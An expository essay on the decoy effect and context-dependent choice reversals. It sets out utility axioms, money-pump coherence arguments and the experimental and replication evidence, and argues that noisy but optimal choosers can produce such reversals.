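# Do context-dependent choice reversals show irrationality? Decoy options, changing goals and the coherence arguments for expected utility

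## Consistent choice, utility and the case for coherence

A choice reversal occurs when someone favours A over B in one setting and B over A in another. Psychologists and economists have found such reversals in people choosing household goods, job applicants and bets. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, also list experiments in which an extra option, visible but unavailable, changed the choices of monkeys, cats and insects. Many economists and philosophers hold that a rational agent acts as if it maximised one stable utility function, roughly a fixed score for each thing the agent might get. An agent whose choices flip with the setting does not seem to fit that description.

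Lee (2014), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a case from the work of the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson in which 95 participants chose between paper shredders. Shredder A cost $56.95 and took seven sheets at a time; shredder B cost $74.54 and took ten. About 21% chose B. When Simonson added a shredder C, which took more sheets than A but fewer than B and cost more than either, the share choosing B rose to 36.2%. Shredder C is a decoy, an added option that is worse in every respect than one of the others (the target, here B) but not worse in every respect than the other (the competitor, here A). The decoy effect is the rise in choices of the target when its decoy is added. Marketing researchers also call it the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect.

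A single shopper who follows the pattern buys A when offered A and B, but buys B when offered A, B and C. Neither A nor B has changed, and she did not want C. Has she made a mistake?

A context-dependent choice reversal is a mistake only if it fails to meet some standard. The usual standard for consistent choice has several parts, which people often treat as one.

### Preference and utility

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A preference is an attitude that compares options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more worth choosing. The basic relation is "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as preferred as B but B is not at least as preferred as A. If each is at least as preferred as the other, the agent is indifferent between them.

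Some economists identify preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. On that view, the shopper's preferences conflict, because her purchases do. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. Her purchases are then evidence of what she judges better, but they may be misleading, since she may have misread a label or been in a hurry.

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that option A's number is at least as high as option B's exactly when the agent likes A at least as much as B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are transitive (defined below) and complete, meaning that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three desserts describe the same preferences as 1, 50 and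 51.

### Three conditions on choice

The shredder shopper violates menu independence, the condition that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed.

- From {A, B, C} the shopper buys B.
- From {A, B} she must then buy B as well, and she buys A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls this condition property alpha, or Chernoff's condition. It is more commonly called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but that name is ambiguous. Davis-Stober and colleagues point out that it has been used for at least three different conditions, and that economists often use it for a stricter one, which requires the ratio between the chances of choosing two options to stay the same whatever other options are available.

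People do not always make the same choice from the same options, and experimenters often see only what share of a group chose each option, so consistency also has a version for probabilities. This version, called regularity, is the condition that adding an option never raises the probability that an existing option is chosen.

- Offered fish or steak, a canteen's diners take fish 40% of the time.
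- If the cook adds lentils, fish may keep its 40% or lose some of it, but it may not climb to 45%.

Regularity is closely related to menu independence. The paper *Contraction consistent stochastic choice correspondence* derives both from a single restriction on how choices change when options are removed from a menu. The rise in Shredder B's share from 21% to 36.2% goes against regularity.

A change in the relative popularity of two options is a weaker sign of inconsistency. Suppose 60 of 100 diners choose trout and 40 choose steak. The cook adds salmon, and 35 of the trout eaters switch to it. Steak now outsells trout by 40 to 25, though no diner has changed her preference between the two. Simonson and Tversky note in *Choice in Context*, their 1992 study of how menus influence consumers, that where tastes differ, a new option can shift the relative shares of the old ones even if every buyer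 is consistent. Regularity is violated only when adding an option raises the absolute share of an existing one.

Transitivity concerns three options compared two at a time. It requires that if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.

- A guest likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water.
- She must then like tea at least as much as water.

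Anyone who gives each option a fixed value and always takes the highest will satisfy all three conditions. Transitivity holds because it holds for numbers: if 9 is at least 7 and 7 is at least 4, then 9 is at least 4. Menu independence holds because the option with the highest value on a long menu still has the highest value after some of its rivals are removed. Regularity follows from applying this to each diner. Everyone who orders fish from the longer menu would also order it from the shorter one, so the longer menu cannot increase the number of fish orders.

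The same reasoning applies in economists' random utility models, which let a person's values fluctuate from one occasion to the next, provided that the fluctuations do not depend on the menu. If fish scores highest of three dishes on a given day, it also scores highest of any two that include it, so regularity still holds, ties aside. The decoy effect has drawn so much attention because ordinary inconsistency, the kind that comes from moods and changing appetites, cannot produce it. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that random utility is compatible with two other well-known menu effects, in which a new option takes choices mainly from a similar one or makes a middling one relatively more popular.

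Recovering a ranking from a record of choices requires slightly more than menu independence. The Stanford entry on preferences adds a condition on ties: if two options are both acceptable, adding others to the menu cannot leave only one of them acceptable. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to what economists call the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Economists look for violations of such axioms to test whether a stable ranking could underlie someone's choices.

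### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far a utility function only ranks options, which is not enough for choices that involve risk. A coin flip between options scored 2 and 4 has an average score of 3, while a flip between options scored 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first flip ranks higher. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second flip now ranks higher. Averaging therefore makes sense only if the distances between scores carry information beyond their order.

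In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed where such distances could come from. They worked with lotteries, a lottery being any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In its modern form their theorem has four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C.
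3. Independence: if B is at least as preferred as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as preferred as one that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. This holds for any C and any p.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C.

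An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

where the O's are the outcomes of lottery L and the p's their probabilities. A result of this kind is a representation theorem: a proof that one can describe preferences obeying certain axioms as maximising a utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The Stanford entry on decision theory illustrates this with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must be 0.75. Set them at 1 and 5 instead, and Bangkok must be 4. Either way it sits three quarters of the way up.

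The independence axiom differs from menu independence, despite their similar names. The axiom concerns whether a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery, while menu independence concerns whether a preference stays the same when other options join or leave the menu. A famous example from the French economist Maurice Allais shows the difference. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

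| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is certain, and L3 to L4 because they will probably get nothing anyway and may as well try for the larger prize. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so by the independence axiom anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should prefer L4 to L3. The usual pattern breaks this axiom but not menu independence, because the two pairs are separate menus and no option is added to either. The shredder shopper, by contrast, breaks menu independence in a choice that involves no lotteries.

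The independence axiom was also stated later than the theorem. Fishburn and Wakker report in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it, but assumed it without notice by applying their mixing operation to whole classes of equally good lotteries. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the axiom in 1950, and confusion about its absence from the original work lasted until 1952.

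The theorem starts from a single ranking of lotteries and does not include menus, the sets of options from which a person chooses. A person's ranking of every pair of lotteries could satisfy all four axioms, yet a third option could still sway her when she chooses among three. To draw conclusions about her choices from the theorem, we must also assume that she picks the option highest in that ranking from every menu. The decoy effect casts doubt on that assumption.

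The other limit is that the theorem does not by itself show whether breaking an axiom does any harm. It concerns which preferences can be described in a certain way and does not involve trades or losses. EJT stresses this in *There are no coherence theorems*, a post written for a philosophy fellowship, to counter a common belief that the theorem shows violators can be exploited.

### Money pumps and what they are meant to establish

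The link to harm comes from a separate argument based on money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates this with a university post in 1955. You hold an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A), and the alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You prefer A to B and B to C for the prestige, but you prefer C to A because the difference in pay is now large. The dean lets you swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. You end up with your original offer and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. Since you wanted each swap, the fault, according to the argument, must lie in the cycle of preferences. A professor who foresaw all three offers could escape this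 simple version, but Gustafsson constructs more elaborate ones to exploit agents with foresight.

A coherence argument generalises the idea: an agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is open to avoidable loss, and so is irrational or will not keep choosing that way. In the popular version, as described in the critical forum essay *On The Independence Axiom*, rational agents must maximise expected utility, the theorem proves it, and anyone who disagrees is a money pump. This version combines at least three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

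The descriptive claim is that people, animals or machines in fact choose as the axioms describe, which experiments can test. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* shows how economists arrive at this claim. They combine a model of how a rational person would choose with the hypothesis that people are largely rational. Findings like Simonson's count directly against this combination.

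The normative claim is that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms. No experiment can refute this, since people may fail to do what rationality requires, just as they make mistakes in arithmetic. The claim has to be supported by argument, and money-pump arguments are the main ones. Gustafsson thinks they succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, and very nearly succeed for continuity. Cases like Allais's count against the claim, because many of the people who violate an axiom in them see nothing to correct on reflection.

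The predictive claim is that sufficiently capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms, whatever they are like at the start. EJT finds this claim among writers on AI safety, who base it on the premise that agents can be exploited unless they can be described as maximising expected utility. According to EJT, that premise seems to originate in a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro on self-improving machines. The predictive claim does not follow from the normative one alone, because something has to push the agent towards consistency, whether training, competition or its own efforts to correct itself. The possibility of a loss that nobody ever inflicts does little to push it. The agent might also avoid the loss in another way while keeping its preferences, which is EJT's own reply to the money pump for completeness.

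### Five questions for any reversal

The shopper's reversal rules out the hypothesis that she chose the option with the highest value on both occasions and that her values were fixed. The reversal alone does not show which part of that hypothesis was wrong. The first question to ask about any reversal is therefore whether the person had the same information both times. The shopper may have learned something from shredder C, such as what a little extra capacity usually costs. If so, her beliefs had changed by the second choice, and neither choice need have been a mistake.

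The philosopher John Broome holds that if the setting affects how an agent sees an option, the description of the option should include that effect. What looked like one option in two settings may then be two different options, in which case there is no reversal. This approach is perhaps too permissive, because someone who redescribes options freely enough can make any behaviour look consistent.

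Choices may differ because the goal has changed. The Stanford entry on preferences notes that preferences change over time as beliefs, values and tastes change. An animal may choose differently when hungry than after a meal, without making a mistake by its own standards either time.

The agent may also have had no ranking to violate. It may have had a preferential gap, meaning that it preferred neither option but did not regard them as equally good, so a small improvement to one need not settle the choice. An agent with such a gap can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday without contradicting its preferences. The dispute over completeness is about whether a rational agent may have such gaps.

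Finally, we can ask whether the agent lost anything. When the shopper switched from A to B, she paid $17.59 more for a machine that takes three more sheets at a time. That is a bad bargain only if the extra capacity is worth less than $17.59 to her, and her two choices imply opposite answers about whether it is. Buying C, the decoy, would have been a clear loss, because B was cheaper and took more sheets. But the decoy drew people towards B, and no other option was both cheaper and more capable than B.

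## A dominated gamble is added: how strong the decoy effect is

### The first experiment

In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) then reported violations of it. In the study, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two figures. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy was a third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. These figures give no reason to choose the decoy over the target, which has the same price and a higher rating, but the decoy is cheaper than the competitor.

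Huber and colleagues compared groups of students and found that adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share rose in 18 of 24 combinations of product, target and decoy, and the average rise ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Decoys that matched the target on its strong attribute but were worse on its weak one, like the $1.80 beer rated 40, added 13 points. Lowering that rating to 30 did not strengthen the effect. A decoy with a smaller price advantage instead of a lower rating, such as a $2.20 beer rated 50, added only 4 points.

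Two weeks later, 93 of the students faced the same choices again with the decoys removed. Among these students, the target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it, a much smaller effect. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) attribute the nine-point rise to these 93 students, but it comes from the comparison between groups.

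The retest also shows how often people switch for reasons other than the decoy. In 69 of 552 pairs of choices, people chose the target when the decoy was present and the competitor when it was absent. In another 40 they did the reverse, which the decoy effect cannot explain. If switches unrelated to the decoy are equally common in both directions, they also account for about 40 of the 69, which leaves about 29 pairs, or 5% of the total, attributable to the decoy.

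### Wedell's gambles

In 1991 the psychologist Douglas Wedell tested the effect on gambles, using a design that pits one decoy against another. Howes and colleagues give an example:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | $12 | $9.96 |
| B | 0.67 | $15 | $10.05 |
| Decoy for A | 0.78 | $10 | $7.80 |
| Decoy for B | 0.62 | $13 | $8.06 |

A offers a better chance of winning and a larger prize than its own decoy, while B offers a larger prize than A's decoy but a worse chance. B is better than its own decoy on both counts, but A offers a smaller prize than B's decoy. Each participant chose once from A, B and A's decoy, and once from A, B and B's decoy. In about 20% of these pairs of choices, the participant chose A when A's decoy was present and B when B's decoy was present.

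Unless A and B are tied, no fixed ranking allows this reversal. Menu independence implies that someone who takes A from the first menu should still take A once the decoy is removed, and that someone who takes B from the second should still take B. These requirements conflict, because removing the decoys leaves the same two gambles in both cases. However, A and B differ by only nine cents in average winnings, so a participant who cared only about the average could lose no more than that by switching between them. Howes and colleagues argue that such reversals can even come from people making the best use of noisy estimates of value.

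Wedell tested whether any inferior third gamble would have had the same effect by using a control decoy that was worse than both of the others. In one problem, described by Castillo (2017) in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, the original gambles were a 0.5 chance of $20 and a 0.3 chance of $33, and the control decoy was a 0.3 chance of $18. The $20 gamble offers a larger prize than the control and better odds, and the $33 gamble offers a larger prize at the same odds. Adding the control made no difference to choices.

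This null result helps to distinguish between two explanations of the decoy effect. The first is that a decoy changes how much weight people give to each attribute. Adding an $18 prize may make the gap between $20 and $33 look smaller, which would favour the safer gamble. The control decoy widens the range of prizes just as an ordinary decoy would, so on this explanation it should also have favoured the safer gamble. The second explanation is that people who cannot easily decide between two options choose the one that is clearly better than a third. The control decoy is worse than both gambles, so it gives them no reason to choose one over the other.

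Castillo points out that Wedell's test was weak, because the control widened the range of prizes only from $13 to $15. He ran a laboratory experiment with real money at stake, using decoys that doubled the range. When these decoys were dominated by only one of the gambles, they had no more influence than the usual decoys, which counts against the first explanation. When they were dominated by both gambles, they shifted choices in the opposite direction, towards the gamble that was stronger on the attribute whose range had been widened, which neither explanation predicts. Castillo also replicated the basic decoy effect, at roughly half the size reported earlier.

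### What a change in shares can show

Experimenters measure the decoy effect in several ways, and some of the results are easier than others to reconcile with fixed utilities. One common measure is the target's relative share, which is its share of the choices between the two original options. When salmon joined trout and steak on the menu in the earlier example, steak's relative share rose from 40% to about 62%, while its absolute share stayed at 40%. If people's tastes differ but each person's stay fixed, adding an option can raise the target's relative share in this way, but not its absolute share. The two measures would agree if nobody chose the decoy, but some participants do choose it, either because they click at random or because real products have features that a two-column table leaves out.

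Differences in taste between people can't explain a reversal within one person. But that person may have wavered, so we need to measure how far reversals towards the target outnumber those away from it, as in the 1982 retest.

Two other menu effects show why relative shares must be interpreted carefully. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, illustrate them with bicycles that differ in weight and price. In the similarity effect, a new bicycle that closely resembles an existing one, without being clearly better or worse, takes buyers mainly from that one, so the dissimilar bicycle gains relative share. In the compromise effect, a new bicycle at one extreme, say lighter and more expensive than the rest, turns an existing one into the middle option and makes it more popular. The decoy effect is the opposite of the similarity effect, because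 a decoy usually resembles the target, yet the target gains relative share.

Castillo also distinguishes two definitions of the decoy effect. Wedell's design compares a menu that contains one option's decoy with a menu that contains the other's, while the usual marketing design compares menus with and without a decoy. A positive result in the marketing design violates regularity, which Castillo considers more serious because regularity is the weakest consistency condition for choice probabilities. As he expected, he found fewer violations of regularity than of the stricter condition that Wedell's design tests.

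### The replication dispute

By 2014 dozens of published experiments had reported the decoy effect, nearly all using options described in numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the effect largely disappears when the options are not described that way. In one study 791 people considered a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When a partly shaded wheel showed the same chances, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

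The decoy effect was also unreliable when options involved tastes or pictures. In a drinks test, adding half-strength grape Kool-Aid to the menu lowered the share choosing ordinary grape from 53% to 39%, just short of statistical significance. Frederick and colleagues found the decoy effect in four of five cases where options were described only by numbers, and in two of five where a picture or description accompanied the numbers. They found no decoy effect in 27 other studies where people could see, taste or read about at least one attribute instead of getting a number for it.

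Those 27 included attempts to repeat published successes. In the best known of these, a magazine sells a web subscription, a more expensive subscription to both web and print, and a print-only subscription at the same price as the combination. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan reported in 2004 that adding the print-only decoy raised the combination's share from 43% to 72% in an MBA class of 59. Frederick and colleagues showed the same materials to 256 picnickers and found that the combination's share was 26% without the decoy and 23% with it.

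Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product. They obtained 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, report that of these attempts, the effect appeared in 24% of the 37 that used numerical scenarios but only 4% of the 54 that used pictures or words. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce two or three positive results in 54 attempts, so the 4% rate is no evidence of an effect.

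Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the critics' scenarios often lacked the conditions the effect needs. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) lists four obstacles from their reply:

- people already strongly prefer the target or the competitor;
- they have trouble seeing that the target beats the decoy;
- they differ widely in how much weight they give to each attribute;
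- they strongly dislike the decoy, or strongly like it.

Some of the failures fit this list well. One of the decoys Frederick and colleagues used was a mouldy apple, which may put people off apples. And a product is not a decoy in the relevant sense if the shopper does not see that it is worse than another.

This defence concedes that the effect is confined to a narrower class of choices. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) observe that earlier studies covered only people who were nearly indifferent between the main options. Even on the defenders' account, a decoy would hardly sway anyone with a clear preference. The defenders' conditions also don't explain every failure to find the effect. Trendl and colleagues (2021) designed a test with film titles that met all the conditions, and they found an effect of precisely zero.

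*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* adds the condition that the decoy must be clearly worse than the target and less clearly worse than the competitor in the chooser's own comparisons, regardless of the dimensions the experimenter assigns. A common laboratory task asks people to pick the largest rectangle. The target might be 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, the decoy is worse only than the target, because it is wider than the competitor. But someone judging by area sees 40 square units for the decoy and 50 for each of the others, so the decoy is much like Wedell's control. Earlier researchers had found that the effect reversed when they arranged such rectangles in a triangle. The 2025 experiments found neither an attraction effect nor a reversal with rectangles in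 that arrangement. They did find an attraction effect with star shapes, for which people chose the target over the decoy more reliably than they chose the competitor over the decoy.

### The 2025 registered report

*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test. In a registered report, a journal accepts the plan of a study before the researchers collect the data, so publication does not depend on the result. Hasan and colleagues recruited 2,293 Americans online, who each made 12 choices among everyday goods, apartments, laptops and cars. Of the participants, 1,996 chose from menus of three options, and the rest saw only the target and competitor, without the decoy. The researchers presented each menu once as a table of numbers and once as bar graphs. They also varied whether the options ran down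 the table or across it, and used all six possible orders of target, competitor and decoy, which gave 24 versions of the three-option task.

The main measure was the target's relative share. Each of the two main options served as the target about equally often, so a share of 0.5 means no effect. The share was significantly above 0.5 in 23 of the 24 versions. In the other it was 0.544, which was significant before a correction for multiple tests but not after. The share averaged 0.623 with numbers and 0.582 with bar graphs. The order of the options made a larger difference. The share was 0.661 when the order was decoy, target, competitor, but 0.561 when it was target, competitor, decoy. The effect was weakest in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy, perhaps because people find it easier to compare adjacent options.

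Listing the options down or across the table made almost no difference (0.603 against 0.602). This failed to replicate earlier experiments, reviewed by Spektor and colleagues, in which swapping rows and columns removed the decoy effect. Hasan and colleagues suggest that participants in the earlier, longer experiments may have developed shortcuts that depended on the layout.

A rough calculation from the counts in the report shows that the target's relative share of 0.6 was a gain in absolute terms as well. The 1,996 participants chose from three options about 23,950 times. They picked the target or the competitor 22,524 times, so the decoy took about 6% of all choices and the target about 57%. Without a decoy, the average target must receive exactly 50%, because whatever one main option gains the other loses. Fixed tastes cannot explain the rise from 50% to about 57%.

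Some caution is still needed, because Hasan and colleagues chose highlighters and paper towels that had shown strong effects in an earlier study. For the apartments, laptops and cars, whose attribute values they devised themselves, the relative share was 0.568 with graphs and 0.586 with numbers, and only 11 of the 24 versions reached significance on that smaller set of choices. Bar graphs also differ only mildly from numbers, since people can compare two bar lengths almost as precisely as two figures. The results show that the effect does not require numerals, but they leave open what happens with photographs, flavours and films.

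The meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* pooled 29,538 observations from 23 papers. It found that the decoy, compromise and similarity effects all reliably change relative shares, but that the decoy and compromise effects change absolute shares only weakly. Much of the literature therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the usual one that adding a decoy makes more people buy the target. Nearly all the studies arranged their options' attributes in one particular way, so the pooled result covers only a small part of the menus people might face.

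### A test with paying customers

Most of these choices were hypothetical. Kato and colleagues looked for the effect in real payments on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese platform where fans pay monthly subscriptions to illustrators and other creators. A creator might offer one reward for 300 yen and a better one for 500, then add a decoy plan at 1,000 yen with the same reward as the 500-yen plan. A devoted fan may still choose the decoy to give the creator more money, so it can raise sales without moving anyone to the 500-yen plan.

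In the first, observational part of the study, Kato and colleagues compared the change in sales for creators who added a decoy in June or July 2021 with the change for creators who did not. The coefficient for the decoy was 0.634 on the natural logarithm of sales. The paper's text describes this as a 0.6% increase, but it corresponds to a rise of about 89%, since e^0.634 is about 1.89. Much of that rise may not be due to the decoy, because creators who redesign their plans may be the ones whose audience is already growing.

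A separate comparison covered 10,000 new subscribers' choices between the two original plans. Among subscribers with no other recent purchases on the platform, the odds of choosing the target over the competitor were 1.7 times as high where creators had added a decoy as where they had not. A few months earlier, before the decoys existed, the odds had been about the same in both groups. The decoy effect predicts this pattern, but the comparison measures only the target's share relative to the competitor's, and creators themselves chose whether to add a decoy.

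In the randomised part of the study, Kato and colleagues e-mailed 7,584 creators to suggest adding a decoy plan and did not e-mail 994 others. Only 4.4% of those who received the e-mail added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The researchers then estimated the decoy's effect on sales for creators who added one because of the e-mail. Their method essentially divides the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in uptake, here 3.5 percentage points, which multiplies any chance difference in sales nearly thirtyfold. It also assumes that the e-mail affected sales only through the decoy. If the e-mail also prompted creators to promote their work more, the estimate would wrongly attribute the resulting sales to the decoy.

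The estimates are too large to believe. The coefficient on log sales was 5.43 (p = 0.054) across all creators and 5.75 (p = 0.005) for the middle half of creators ranked by earlier sales. The second coefficient would mean that a decoy multiplies sales by more than 300, not that it raises them by 5.7%, as the paper's text says. Even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval implies nearly a sixfold rise.

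The increase also does not fit a decoy effect well. A decoy that moved fans from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan should have raised the average payment per supporter, but only the number of supporters rose. Kato and colleagues came closest to isolating the decoy effect when they examined new customers' average payments on only the two original plans. They found no clear change across all creators (p = 0.317). Payments rose for the middle half of creators (p = 0.049), but that is one barely significant result among three subgroups.

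## Why a decoy can sway a chooser who maximises expected value

Fixed tastes alone cannot produce the decoy effect, but they can when combined with imperfect arithmetic. Few people see at a glance whether an 83% chance of $12 is worth more than a 67% chance of $15, but anyone can see that 83 is more than 67 and that 12 is less than 15. Howes and colleagues modelled a chooser who uses both the difficult calculation and the easy comparisons to win as much as possible on average. In their simulations, she reverses her choices when a decoy moves, and she would win less if she did not.

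### Two imperfect readings of a gamble

The chooser in the model faces three gambles and takes four steps.

1. She estimates the value of each gamble by multiplying its chance of winning by its prize. Each estimate contains a random error, called calculation noise.
2. She compares the gambles two at a time, noting which has the better odds and which the larger prize, or that they are about equal. She sometimes gets a comparison wrong, but these mistakes are at least partly independent of the errors in her estimates.
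3. She works out what each gamble is worth on average, given her estimates, her comparisons and the kinds of gamble she usually meets.
4. She takes the gamble with the highest average.

Howes and colleagues carried out the third step by generating between one and fifty billion sets of gambles, recording what the chooser would observe in each, and averaging the true values of all the sets that led to the same observations.

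In each of these steps, the chooser treats the decoy like any other gamble. Her arithmetic is imperfect, so the comparisons give her evidence that she would not need if she could calculate perfectly. Adding a third gamble gives her four more comparisons.

A simple case shows why this evidence favours the target. Suppose the chooser cannot calculate the options' values at all, and knows only that three options come at random from the same source and that the target, B, is better than the decoy, D. The three options have six equally likely rankings, and B is above D in three of them: B-A-D, B-D-A and A-B-D. B is also above A in two of those three, so learning that B is better than D raises the probability that B is better than A from 1/2 to 2/3.

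Wedell's gambles can illustrate this more fully, in a simplified version of the model that does not come from Howes and colleagues. In this version, the probability of winning and the rescaled prize are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chooser knows only how the gambles rank on each. Of two random numbers between 0 and 1, the higher averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3. Of three, the averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Because probability and prize are independent, a gamble's average value is the average probability for its rank multiplied by the average prize for its rank.

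| Menu | A (0.83 chance of $12) | B (0.67 chance of $15) | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222 | – |
| With A's decoy (0.78 chance of $10) | 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.1875 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125 |
| With B's decoy (0.62 chance of $13) | 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 |

Without a decoy, A and B have the same expected value. A's decoy has odds between those of A and B, which suggests that B's odds are low, and a smaller prize than either, which suggests that A's prize is not especially small. A's expected value is now twice B's, and on these assumptions A is the better gamble in five out of six such menus. B's decoy has the opposite effect. Someone who knew only the ranks and wanted to win as much as possible on average would therefore have to choose A when A's decoy is present and B when B's is.

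Ranks alone do not predict people's choices on every menu. In the earlier control problem, the gambles were a 0.5 chance of $20, a 0.3 chance of $33 and an inferior 0.3 chance of $18. The last two have the same odds, so the rank-only chooser scores the $20 gamble at 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.333, and the $33 gamble at 1/3 × 3/4, or 0.25. If the inferior gamble instead offered $20 at the lowest odds, the two scores would swap. The rank-only chooser would therefore reverse its preference here too, which Wedell's participants did not reliably do. The full model, whose chooser also has estimates of value, reproduces their behaviour.

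### What the full model predicts

When Howes and colleagues set calculation noise to zero, the reversals disappeared. Reversals became more frequent as the estimates got noisier and less frequent as mistakes in the comparisons increased. A chooser who used both estimates and comparisons also won more than one who used only estimates, and her advantage grew as the estimates got worse.

Howes and colleagues fitted the model to Wedell's data by adjusting the calculation noise, the rate of comparison mistakes and the weight that the chooser gave to probabilities. The fitted model's predictions were within 1.2 percentage points of his results on average. The researchers also fitted the model using only the reversals away from the target, a measure of random switching. This version still predicted reversals towards the target in the right conditions, but more of them than Wedell had found. His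 participants apparently made less use of the decoy than an ideal chooser with the same noise would have.

The same assumptions produce the compromise effect, although its size depends on the range of prizes the chooser is used to. They also produce the similarity effect, but only because the new gamble and the target split the choices that the target would otherwise get, as in the earlier example of salmon and trout.

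Phantom decoys, which are better than the target but unavailable to the chooser, are a harder test. In the model, seeing a phantom makes the target look worse. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer found this effect in 2012, when they showed people three gambles for eight seconds and then removed the best. But in 2007 Pettibone and Wedell had found that phantoms usually made the target more popular in choices among consumer goods. In one of their experiments, only 27 of 262 participants showed a consistent effect in the predicted direction. A later study by Scarpi and Pizzi suggests that timing matters. A phantom helped the target if people knew beforehand that the phantom was unavailable, and hurt the target if they found out only after trying to choose the phantom. Howes and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes the same prediction in both cases.

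In *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Chen, Chang and Howes dropped the assumption that the chooser makes every observation. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step it could choose a gamble or, for a small penalty, either estimate one gamble's value or compare two gambles on one feature. It gained a point for choosing the best gamble and lost a point for choosing any other. An agent that could make both kinds of observation earned more than agents limited to one, and it showed the decoy, compromise and similarity effects. Increasing the penalty for observations weakened the decoy effect, because the agent gathered less information.

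### When one gamble is clearly better

Switching between Wedell's main gambles barely changed the expected payoff. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) tested larger differences in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*. In their first experiment, 47 people at the University of Manchester each made 256 choices among gambles displayed as coloured grids. The expected values of the target and competitor differed by 0, 3, 6 or 9 points. The decoy effect was reliable at gaps of 0 and 3 points but not at 6 or 9. A gap of 3 could mean choosing a gamble worth 8 points on average over one worth 11.

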